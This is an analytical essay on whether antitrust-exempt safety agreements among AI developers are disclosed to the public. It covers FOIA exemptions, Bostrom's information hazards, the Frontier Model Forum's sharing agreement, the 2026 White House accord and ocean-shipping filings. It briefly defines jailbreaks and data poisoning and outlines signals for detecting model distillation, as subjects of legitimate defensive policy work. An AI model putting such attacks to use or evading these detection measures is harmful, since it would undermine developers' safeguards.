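# Public Disclosure of Exempted AI Safety Agreements and the Risk of Revealing Dangerous Information

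## What notification of an exempted agreement reveals, and why some of it may be dangerous

United States antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, output or territories. An antitrust exemption is a statutory rule under which specified conduct between competitors does not violate that law. Varney (2011), who then headed the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ), estimated that about thirty federal statutes exempt some conduct, limit the law's application to it or limit the penalties. Such statutes often require notification, meaning that the companies file their agreement, or a description of it, with a government agency. Depending on the statute, the agency may publish the filing in full or with passages removed, report on it to Congress, or keep it sealed.

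Developers of the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have reasons to want exempted safety agreements, under which they might test each other's models, warn each other of attacks, or postpone a model's release until they have dealt with a danger found in testing (a coordinated delay). A filing about such a delay may have to explain the danger. Customers and rivals have a good claim to read the explanation because the delay disadvantages them, but it could also help someone who wants to exploit the danger.

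### What the Sherman Act forbids, and what an exemption takes away

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The U.S. Code's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty* sets a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, and for an individual a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both.

Any contract restrains the people who sign it, so courts do not read the Sherman Act's ban on "every" contract in restraint of trade literally. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that they usually apply one of two standards. They condemn price fixing, market division and limits on output *per se*, presuming harm without hearing arguments about good motives. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition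 against the harms to it. Benefits of other kinds count for little. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. An AI company may therefore struggle to justify an agreement by arguing that it saves lives.

How much to worry depends on the form of the agreement. Felstead analyzes a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause similar work until someone has investigated and put precautions in place. If each developer decides independently to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the developers sign a contract to pause, they are agreeing to curtail research and supply, and Felstead sees a considerable risk that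 a court would condemn this *per se* as an output restriction. Using a shared outside auditor who applies objective tests might give them an arguable case for the rule of reason. A pause required by statute or regulation would not violate antitrust law. An exemption therefore matters most for the signed contract, which is also the arrangement that customers and rivals have most reason to watch.

Besides government prosecutors, private parties and state attorneys general can sue over antitrust violations. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whom a violation injures in "business or property" may sue for three times the damage, plus a reasonable attorney's fee. A business that overpaid a cartel by $2 million can recover $6 million. Private parties may also ask a court to stop a violation that threatens them with loss, under the U.S. Code's *Injunctive relief for private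 parties; exception; costs* (2024). A state attorney general may sue for triple damages on behalf of the people who live in the state, under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. This matters when each resident has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

Exemptions remove antitrust claims to different degrees. The 2007 *Report and Recommendations* of the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress set up to review the antitrust laws, gives examples from both ends of the range. The programme that matches medical graduates to hospital residencies has immunity. Doctors who sit on panels reviewing other doctors' conduct have limited protection from damages, but a court can still order them to stop. A full exemption for a coordinated delay of an AI model would remove the federal antitrust claims of customers who went without the better model or paid more for the older one,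 rivals whom the agreement shut out, and state attorneys general who might have sued on behalf of residents.

### What publication is for

According to the Antitrust Modernization Commission, exemptions need scrutiny because their benefits go to a small group with a strong incentive to lobby for them, while their costs fall on a large population through higher prices, reduced output or slower innovation. Each person's share of the cost is usually too small to justify fighting the exemption, so Congress is unlikely to hear from the people it hurts. Publishing the agreements cannot solve this problem, but it gives those people, and the journalists and lawyers who might act for them, information they can use.

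Companies that go beyond the conduct an exemption covers remain liable, but an injured party needs to know that an agreement exists before it can sue. A customer who sees a six-month gap between two model releases cannot tell whether engineering trouble, one company's own caution or a contract with a competitor caused it, and only the contract can violate Section 1. The injured party also has to find out in time, because the U.S. Code bars a damages suit that starts more than four years after the claim arose. Courts can extend that period if conspirators fraudulently hid their conduct, but companies that had lawfully filed a sealed notice could argue that they had hidden nothing.

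A firm that an agreement shuts out of the market needs to know the agreement's terms more than the fact that it exists. Suppose the largest developers agree that nobody should release a model above a certain capability without a testing programme that costs $50 million a year. That may be sound safety policy, but it may also keep out every smaller competitor. A firm that reads the clause can object to the agency before it loses a year's sales.

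Congress needs the record to judge the exemption itself. The commission recommended that any immunity expire unless Congress renews it, that Congress first create a full public record, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside DOJ, report on likely competitive effects before any vote on renewal. These recommendations depend on someone outside the companies knowing how they have used the exemption.

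Publication should also deter companies from adding terms that have nothing to do with safety, such as a clause on prices or a promise not to hire each other's researchers, because executives would expect their customers to read them. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, since there is no record of agreements that companies never made.

Notification may also deter companies from using the exemption, a drawback unrelated to dangerous information. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that legal uncertainty deters companies from cooperating on safety even where the cooperation would probably survive a lawsuit. A company that fears a lawsuit may be just as afraid of a published notice that invites one. The commission rejected arguments from uncertainty. In its view, litigation risk is a normal part of doing business that hundreds of thousands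 of American firms manage every day, and no industry deserves special relief from it. That reply is convincing where the parties and their customers are the ones who lose if an agreement falls through. It is weaker for AI safety, because the people hurt by the lack of a safety agreement may have no dealings with either company. The case for an exemption is therefore stronger here than the commission's general rule suggests, though the commission's demand for narrow terms and an expiry date still applies in full.

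### Information hazards

Disclosure can also create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper lists about thirty types, four of which matter most for a filing about AI.

A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In AI, the exact text of a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards would be another.

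An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details, because a capable person can work those out alone. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make imitators more likely to succeed. A filing that disclosed that ordinary further training on public data had enabled a model to find unknown flaws in banking software would save a competent team much of the search for a method, even if it gave no instructions.

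Attention hazards involve information that is already published. A malicious person has many options and does not know which are good. If three leading companies restrict their models because of one of the hundreds of techniques that researchers have published, they have shown that person which one to look into.

A signalling hazard arises when an action reveals a hidden quality of the person or organisation that takes it. Bostrom gives the example of scholars who avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of what working on it would suggest about them. Similarly, joining a delay agreement suggests that a developer has, or expects soon to have, a model worth delaying and therefore worth stealing.

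The catalogue is broader than the law should adopt. It also includes the intellectual property hazard, in which a competitor obtains a firm's know-how, and the embarrassment hazard, in which a disclosure damages a reputation. Both fit the definition because harm to a company counts as harm. But a company that wants to protect a trade secret or is embarrassed by a failed safety test has a strong motive to tell an agency that disclosure would endanger the public. A rough way to distinguish public danger from harm to the company is to ask whether publication would still hurt anyone if the company closed tomorrow, for example by helping someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network. If not, the company was protecting itself.

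Some facts are both embarrassing and dangerous. A weakness in a company's security is dangerous only until the company repairs it, which is a reason to delay publication rather than keep the weakness secret permanently. Secrecy that protects a company's reputation can also sometimes benefit the public. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that members voiced less dissent after the Fed adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts. Engineers who know that their description of a failure will be published may also be less frank, which would give both the agency and the public a worse account.

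Bostrom does not try to measure how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his typology alone cannot justify withholding information. He also notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

### Five layers of a filing

A filing contains at least five kinds of information: the existence of the agreement, its parties, its restrictions, the finding that prompted it, and the security practices it describes. How valuable each kind is depends on whether the reader is a potential plaintiff or a potential attacker.

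Existence looks the most harmless. A plaintiff gains a great deal from it, since an agreement is the element of a Section 1 case that is hardest to see from outside. The attacker's gain depends on what else the attacker knows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that some developer has a model with a particular dangerous ability. Suppose also that developers with such a model would file a delay agreement half the time, and developers without one only one time in twenty. On learning of a filing, the observer should raise the estimate from 10% to about 53%, since

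(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real filings. If companies file only in an emergency, anyone who learns of a filing can infer that there is an emergency, even if the filing's entire contents are secret.

OpenAI's charter contains a real commitment close to this, which Felstead calls the Assist Clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the charter says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. Felstead worries that such an arrangement might violate Section 1, but notifying an agency of it could also reveal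 dangerous information. If the agency's public register showed that OpenAI had agreed to stop competing with another developer and help it, readers who knew the charter could infer that OpenAI probably thought the other developer was within about two years of AGI. Competing companies and foreign governments would then have an incentive to speed up their own AGI work.

Secrecy may not be the best remedy for this. If developers without the dangerous model filed similar agreements four times in ten, as a routine precaution, the same observer's estimate would rise only from 10% to about 12%. So an agreement that companies sign and file before any test has failed reveals little until they give notice that they have activated it. An agency could publish the standing agreement at once and withhold the activation date for some months, though customers would not know of the activation during that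 time. Sealing everything also carries a risk, because an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable, as Bostrom points out.

From the parties' names, a plaintiff can learn whom to sue, an excluded firm can see that it is excluded, and others can estimate how much of the market the group controls. In an industry with a handful of leading developers, the names are of little use to a thief, who already knows who those developers are. An unusual member can reveal more. If two general AI companies sign with a small firm that builds models for designing proteins, the small firm's name suggests what the agreement is about.

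A plaintiff most needs to know the agreement's restrictions. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies have kept to the exempted conduct, how long the delay will last, or whether it extends to products that raise no safety problem. But publishing a restriction can be dangerous when it repeats the finding behind it. For example, "No party will release a model that can do X" reveals X. The companies could avoid naming X by agreeing that "No party will release a model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power before March 1," but this restrains more models than the danger requires, which harms competition. Careful drafting can reduce the conflict between informing plaintiffs and withholding dangerous information, but will not eliminate it.

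The interests in disclosure and secrecy conflict over the safety finding. A plaintiff or congressional committee wants to know whether the safety reason was genuine or a pretext for slowing a rival, but the proof may be a test report full of data and idea hazards. The plaintiff needs confidence that the finding is true, which a competent independent person could provide without publishing the method. The US government tried something related in 2011–2012, when it sought to have two bird flu papers published without their dangerous details.

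Details of a company's security practices are of little use to a plaintiff but very useful to an attacker. They include how the company stores its models, who has access, and what its monitoring would miss. In most cases an agency could withhold these details with almost no loss of accountability. Withholding is harder to justify when a security practice is itself a restraint of trade. Developers might agree, for example, to cut off customers they suspect of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. This could fairly be called security, but a customer who loses service at three companies in the same week has a strong interest in knowing that the companies acted together and what rule they applied.

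### What the Freedom of Information Act allows an agency to withhold

Even when no statute requires publication, a filing can become public through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions from disclosure applies. (These are unrelated to antitrust exemptions.) If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part, so it may release some of a filing's five layers and withhold others.

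None of the nine exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act protects information simply because it is dangerous. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of the Puget Sound area had asked for data and maps on the effects of possible explosions at a naval weapons depot. The Navy refused, saying that release would threaten the security of the base and its neighbours, and relied on an exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court held that the data and maps were not personnel rules, so the government would have to fit its concern under another exemption or ask Congress for a new one. An agency that wants to withhold a dangerous AI finding has the same two options, and there are four existing exemptions it could consider.

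Exemption 1 covers properly classified information on national defence or foreign policy. Executive Order 13526 (2009) lets officials classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and they can identify or describe the damage to national security that its release could cause. DOJ's own assessment of a filed test result could meet those conditions. It is less clear whether a result that a company produced for itself would meet them.

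The most straightforward way to withhold a notice is FOIA's Exemption 3, which applies when another statute requires secrecy. If Congress passed that statute after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, it must expressly cite the exemption. A 2026 bill on AI collaboration would have companies send DOJ notices that it may not release to the public, which is the kind of secrecy Exemption 3 is meant to accommodate.

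Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a person. It will be the most important exemption for most agreements between companies, and the Supreme Court widened it in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food stamp payments. For decades most courts had required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm, and the newspaper won in the lower courts on that test. The Supreme Court rejected the test because the word "confidential" in the statute does not imply such harm. The majority held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has received it under an assurance of privacy. It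 left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer and two other justices dissented in part and would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

An AI company that has always kept its agreements private, and that receives a promise of privacy from DOJ, can probably keep commercial terms from the public without showing that release would hurt the company or anyone else. The exemption protects the company's interest, so it covers information that is dangerous to the public only when that information is also commercial. It also doesn't cover everything a company might want to hide. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on whether the government could withhold the names of companies that had supplied it with an execution drug. The court held that possible commercial consequences of disclosure did not by themselves make such information "commercial".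 An AI company that wanted to hide its name because signing the agreement might alarm investors or attract hackers would have to address that ruling.

Exemption 7 protects records that the government compiles for law enforcement, but only when disclosure threatens a harm listed in the statute. Three of those harms could matter here: interference with enforcement proceedings, disclosure of investigative techniques where it could help people evade the law, and danger to someone's life or physical safety. The last is the closest FOIA comes to Bostrom's concept of an information hazard. But an agency must first show that it compiled the record for law enforcement, and a notice that companies file routinely in exchange for immunity may not qualify. If DOJ later opened an investigation into the agreement, it would have a stronger case for withholding the notice.

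To keep an agreement's existence secret, an agency would have to refuse to confirm or deny that it holds any record of it. Courts have accepted such refusals since the 1970s, when the CIA gave that answer to a journalist who had asked about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to raise a Soviet submarine. The refusal is lawful only where an exemption covers the fact that records exist. A commercial promise of privacy seems a weak basis for withholding the fact that competitors have agreed to stop competing.

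FOIA's exemptions mostly permit withholding rather than require it, so an official may release a filing unless another law, such as the Trade Secrets Act, forbids it. FOIA also "is not authority to withhold information from Congress", so an agency cannot cite it to keep an AI agreement from a committee with responsibility for the subject. However, the provision does not require the agency to volunteer anything, and a committee can hardly ask for a sealed notice it has never heard of. DOJ reads the provision as covering each house and its committees, but not individual members who ask on their own account. Under that reading, those members would have the same rights to the filing as any other member of the public.

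## What AI companies already share with each other, and what outsiders can see

Leading AI developers already cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption, so no exemption statute requires them to file anything. Outsiders know only what the companies and the government choose to release and what journalists find out. Some of the cooperation is public. Felstead cites a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and OpenAI then published its findings. Outsiders can see much less of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement and of the talks that three developers held in 2026. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is public, but its results may not be published.

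### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading AI companies launched in July 2023, partly to set up secure ways to share safety information. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of them signed an agreement to exchange information about risks specific to the most advanced models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary, and so far only members take part.

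The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, for example through jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) or data poisoning (tampering with its training data). Threats are attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and this category includes information about who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or operating without human control.

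The fullest public account is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which came out in May. Members may use what they receive for only nine purposes:

- detecting threats
- planning responses to incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- safety-specific model development
- internal safety policy
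- monitoring for misuse
- finding weaknesses in their own systems

These limits matter for competition because a rival that receives a report about a dangerous capability also learns how good the other company's model is. A member that learns that a competitor's unreleased model can find software flaws on its own may test its own models for the same ability, but presumably may not use the news to decide when to launch a competing product. However, the same executives might make both decisions.

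According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate work or an attack. It plans to share some of its tools with a wider group without publishing them, citing their "information hazards", Bostrom's term.

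Felstead wrote in 2025 that there were "very few public details" about how the sharing works. The Forum has since released the list of permitted uses and the examples of what members have shared, but not the agreement itself. A contributor to an online discussion wrote in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that they could not find out how anyone would enforce the agreement, or whether anyone would. The Forum has not publicly explained who decides whether information qualifies, who inside each company receives it, or what happens to a member that misuses it, and it has not named an outside monitor. It says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but outsiders cannot verify this.

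### What antitrust law kept off the agenda

The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026, and much of his testimony concerned distillation. He explained that distillation passes on the original model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). At the hearing he estimated that the lead of American models over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He thought distillation was part of the reason, but did not separate its effect from that of other causes.

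Meserole told the House subcommittee that the information needed to stop distillation is spread across many companies (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Because of antitrust law, however, the Forum had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

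There is a legal reason for treating the two subjects differently. Companies identify distillation by comparing evidence, but to counter it they might jointly cut off a customer or restrict who can buy a model, which could violate Section 1. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of a limited release. If several American companies have comparable models, a Chinese developer can distil whichever one is easiest to reach, so restricting access works only if all the companies do it. A court might treat that as an agreement to limit output. The article's authors helped develop the 2026 bill that would exempt such cooperation, so they have a stake in the argument, but Felstead sees the same legal risk in a contract to pause.

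Meserole did not specify what data companies would need to pool. Just Security takes a list from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank:

- **Account indicators** could include payment details that many supposedly unrelated accounts have in common.
- **Network origins** are the internet addresses from which requests arrive. These are easy to disguise. A Google witness at the hearing described how her company had shut down a network of relay computers in January, which more than 500 malicious groups had been using to hide their location and, in some cases, to distil models.
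- **Behavioural patterns** might include long runs of systematically varied questions that no ordinary customer would ask.
- **Hashed prompts** are short codes computed from the text of a request. Two companies can compare codes to learn whether they received the same prompt, without showing each other the prompt itself. With an ordinary hash this works only for identical text, so an attacker could avoid a match by changing one word.

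All of this is information about customers, and a start-up that runs large automated tests could look much like a distiller.

People outside the Forum cannot check how far its members have gone in sharing information. A web article on choosing AI vendors, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share methods of detecting distillation and information about customers who broke their terms of service. Two months later, Meserole described something more tentative. The accounts may be compatible, since exchanging detection methods could be the cautious discussion he had in mind.

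In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation. He also asked the government to clarify when sensitive information that companies give it voluntarily might become public. This suggests that possible disclosure under FOIA may already discourage companies from talking to agencies. Meserole speaks for an organisation that the companies support, so his account of what deters them may be self-interested, but he is one of the few people in a position to know.

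### The 2026 talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had been discussing a body to set standards for the industry. The discussions began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been talking for several weeks. He did not think they needed an antitrust waiver, according to Asianet Newsable, which relayed a Bloomberg report.

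Lehane's confidence contrasts with the caution that Meserole described in June, perhaps because the talks appear to have concerned cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow or halt development. But this is an inference from a briefing by one of the participants, since nobody has reported a written agreement, a list of topics or an outside observer.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Amodei disclosed in late November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Nothing suggests that Anthropic coordinated these delays with anyone, but if a competitor had delayed a model in the same weeks, no public document would have shown whether the two companies had agreed to do so.

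### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

The accord's one-page text is public. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Unlike the Forum, the accord includes Nvidia and xAI but not Microsoft or Amazon.

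Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different rigour.

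In early December, officials met the signatories and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. The auditors will report to that committee, and none of the four promises requires a company to publish the auditors' findings.

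The table sorts what outsiders know about each arrangement into the five layers of a filing.

| | Forum agreement | Three-company talks | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Exists, unpublished | None known | Public |
| Monitor | No known outside monitor | None known | Each company's auditor and board committee |
| Existence | Public since March 2025 | Public since September 2026 | Public since signing |
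| Parties | Public | Public | Public |
| Restrictions | Public in summary: three categories, nine permitted uses | Unknown | Public |
| Safety findings | Private, apart from general examples | Unknown | None in the text; audit results go to the board |
| Security practices | Private | Unknown | Public only as general promises |

### Is the secrecy justified?

There is a strong case for keeping safety findings and security practices secret. Attackers could immediately use a published collection of working jailbreaks, and distillers could abandon any accounts they found on a published list of suspicious ones. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. It warns in particular against rules that would require companies to report to regulators because they take part in an information-sharing group. That is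 a good objection to a law requiring a notice for every exchange, but a much weaker objection to publishing the standing agreement once.

Neither argument explains why the contract itself is private. The Forum has already published the categories and the permitted uses, apparently without harm, and clauses on admission, enforcement and expulsion would be of little use to an attacker. If the contract also describes how members transmit files securely, the Forum could leave those passages out. Publication might help a plaintiff's lawyer, but that is a risk to the members, not to the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made a similar argument in a coalition letter to Trump, saying that the government's own unpublished framework for reviewing advanced models must be public. The comparison is imperfect because a government has duties of openness that private companies lack, but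 an antitrust exemption would be a privilege granted by the government.

Smaller firms have the most to lose from a private contract. Just Security notes that no start-up or smaller company belongs to the Forum. The Forum says it began with its members because they are at the frontier of AI development, and it plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. Going slowly is reasonable because each new recipient makes a leak more likely. But if a jailbreak worked on both the members' models and a start-up's, the members could repair theirs while the start-up suffered a series of embarrassing breaches and lost its customers to them, even if nobody intended this. The public would also be harmed, since the start-up's model would remain open to misuse.

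At the June hearing, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that intelligence agencies keep software flaws secret so they can exploit them. He cited EternalBlue, a flaw that the National Security Agency knew about and hostile groups later used. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a better motive, because they share flaws in order to fix them, but a firm outside the group could likewise be left unaware of a flaw. Before the 2025 agreement, the Forum had helped alert researchers at its member companies to jailbreaks, but Anthropic had published these, so any developer could read about them. Outsiders cannot tell whether members now publish less because they have a private channel.

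There is no public evidence that the Forum has unfairly shut out a competitor. This is only weak reassurance, because the Forum has not published its admission criteria, whether it has refused other applicants, or whether a shared warning has led to a start-up losing access to a model. A start-up would need this information to tell whether it had been treated unfairly.

The accord poses a different problem for smaller firms. Its promises are public, but six very large companies are still meeting to work out the standards that will define those promises, and the signatories suggest that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has attacked Amodei's proposals for mandatory audits and assessments, arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models cannot.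 Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Both points could be right, in which case the cost of each requirement would need to be weighed against the risk it reduces. Smaller firms cannot contribute to that judgement if they see the standards only after the large companies have settled them.

Publishing the Forum's contract would not show outsiders whether members follow it. Someone independent would have to inspect records of what members exchanged and which firms they turned away. The auditors that the accord's signatories have promised to hire could in principle do similar work, but their task is to check whether safety controls function, and nobody has asked them to look for harm to competitors.

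## Ocean shipping agreements: the full text is published

Shipping lines that want an antitrust exemption in the United States must file their agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), which publishes the text online. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, has not published its members' contract.

Container lines share space on one another's ships, agree on timetables and, in some groups, have set common rates. The Shipping Act of 1984 exempts such arrangements from the antitrust laws once the carriers have filed the agreement and it has taken effect. According to CustomsMobile's *Exemption from antitrust laws*, which reproduces the statute, the exemption also covers conduct that a carrier had a reasonable basis to think a filed agreement allowed, even if the carrier read the agreement too broadly.

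### From filing to taking effect

*Ocean Common Carrier and Marine Terminal Operator Agreements*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires the filed text to be "clear and definite in its terms" and to contain the parties' complete present understanding. An oral understanding counts as an agreement, so carriers must write it down to file it.

Under the U.S. Code's *Content requirements* and the sections that follow it, the FMC sends a notice to the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, within seven days of the filing and asks interested people for relevant information. The notice names the parties, summarises the agreement and gives a deadline for comments, which is usually soon. When the Federal Maritime Commission (2025) announced an amendment to one agreement, it asked for comments within 12 days.

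The agreement then takes effect on the 45th day after filing, or on the 30th day after the notice appears, whichever is later. The FMC can shorten the wait if the carriers ask, but not to less than 14 days after the notice. It can also ask the carriers for more information before the period ends. A new 45-day period then starts when the carriers have sent everything requested, or have sent what they are willing to send and explained why they are withholding the rest. Only a federal court can extend this second period.

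Agreements do not need the FMC's approval. The FMC can reject a filing that lacks the required content, but to block an agreement because of its effect on competition, it must ask a federal court for an injunction. It must first conclude that the agreement is likely, by reducing competition, to unreasonably raise transport costs or unreasonably cut service. If the FMC does nothing, the agreement takes effect and can last indefinitely, because the statute forbids the FMC to limit an agreement to a fixed term. By contrast, the Antitrust Modernization Commission recommended that immunity expire unless Congress renews it.

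### The agreement is public, and almost everything else is confidential

The Shipping Act separates agreements from confidential material in one sentence, which CustomsMobile's *Nondisclosure of information* reproduces. It exempts information and documents "other than an agreement" from FOIA and bars the FMC from making them public unless they are relevant to an administrative or judicial proceeding. Either house of Congress and its authorised committees may still see them. FOIA's Exemption 3 recognises this kind of secrecy statute.

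The confidential filings include the meeting minutes that some carriers must submit and the economic data in their regular monitoring reports. They also include the Information Form required with certain agreements, on which carriers describe the agreement's purpose and the commercial circumstances that led them to sign it, according to FindLaw. The public can therefore read what the carriers may do, but only the FMC receives their reasons.

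The current rule, in CustomsMobile's *Confidentiality of submitted material*, also exempts all comments from the public from disclosure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Comment* (2011) protected them only if the commenter asked and gave a legal basis. The current exemption may encourage a small exporter to complain about a carrier it depends on, but it also prevents exporters from learning that others have the same complaint.

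### The Gemini Cooperation, May to September 2024

Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd, then the world's second and fifth largest container lines, filed the Gemini Cooperation Agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) on 31 May 2024. They wanted to share ships between the United States, Asia, the Middle East and Europe, with large ships calling at the major ports and shuttle services connecting the others. The FMC published its notice in early June and took comments until 18 June, according to its *FMC Seeks Public Comments on New Maersk & Hapag-Lloyd Cooperative Agreement* (2024). The text of the agreement was already in the FMC's online library.

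The agreement would have taken effect on 15 July, but on 12 July the FMC asked the carriers for more information, saying that the filing "lacks sufficient detail to allow for a complete analysis" of the agreement's effects on competition. The Federal Maritime Commission's *FMC Issues Request for Additional Information Regarding Gemini Agreement* (2024) adds that the FMC does not publish the information it requests because it is commercially sensitive. The Maritime Executive's *FMC Defers Approval of Maersk-Hapag Cooperation for Competitive Review* (2024) reported that the carriers called the request "fairly standard". They had no reason to hurry, since the service was not due to start until February 2025.

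A second notice gave the public 15 more days to comment. The carriers answered the FMC on 26 July, which started the new 45-day period. DOJ's Antitrust Division submitted a 13-page comment on 15 August and made it public. The FMC keeps other comments confidential unless the commenters release them, so its public file does not show how many exporters, ports or rival carriers commented.

The agreement took effect on 9 September, 101 days after the filing. According to *Gemini Cooperation Agreement to Take Effect* (Federal Maritime Commission, 2024), the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) had "not determined to seek an injunction", and it began monitoring the carriers that day. Two of its commissioners made clear that this was not an endorsement. In *Statement of Commissioners Carl W. Bentzel and Max M. Vekich* (2024), they complained that the law allowed them only ninety days in all to obtain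 extensive economic data, analyse it and get an injunction before the agreement took effect. They supported a bill, H.R. 2710, that would let the FMC block an agreement itself and let third parties intervene in the proceedings.

### What outsiders learned from the text

The Department of Justice (2024) comment goes through the published agreement article by article and shows how much a careful reader could learn from it. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd could agree on the number, size and speed of the ships in the shared network, the ports and timetables, when ships would enter or leave service, and how much cargo each carrier would transfer at hubs outside the United States. Neither could pass on its space to an unaffiliated carrier without the other's consent, and Maersk alone would run the shuttles to smaller ports.

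Customers and competitors can learn a good deal from these terms. An importer can see that two former rivals will decide together how much capacity to offer. A small carrier hoping to rent space from one of them can see that the other has a veto. The trade body Shipping Australia (2024) also took its description of the network from the copy on the FMC's website.

The published agreement let the carriers "discuss and agree on the financial terms" for using space on each other's ships but did not state those terms. It also mentioned shared costs without saying how the carriers would divide them. DOJ explained that both could change the carriers' incentives to compete. If Hapag-Lloyd had to pay Maersk a high fee for every container it put on a Maersk ship, for example, it would have less to gain from undercutting Maersk to win a customer.

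### Did publication constrain the carriers?

DOJ thought the text was too general to restrain anyone. The agreement let the carriers set up any committees they considered necessary, which DOJ saw as a possible channel for collusion. It barred the exchange of commercially sensitive information except where the agreement itself permitted it, and it left each company's own compliance staff to check that the rules were followed. DOJ called these safeguards "little more than general admonitions to comply with the law" and urged the FMC to have any ambiguous provisions modified or removed.

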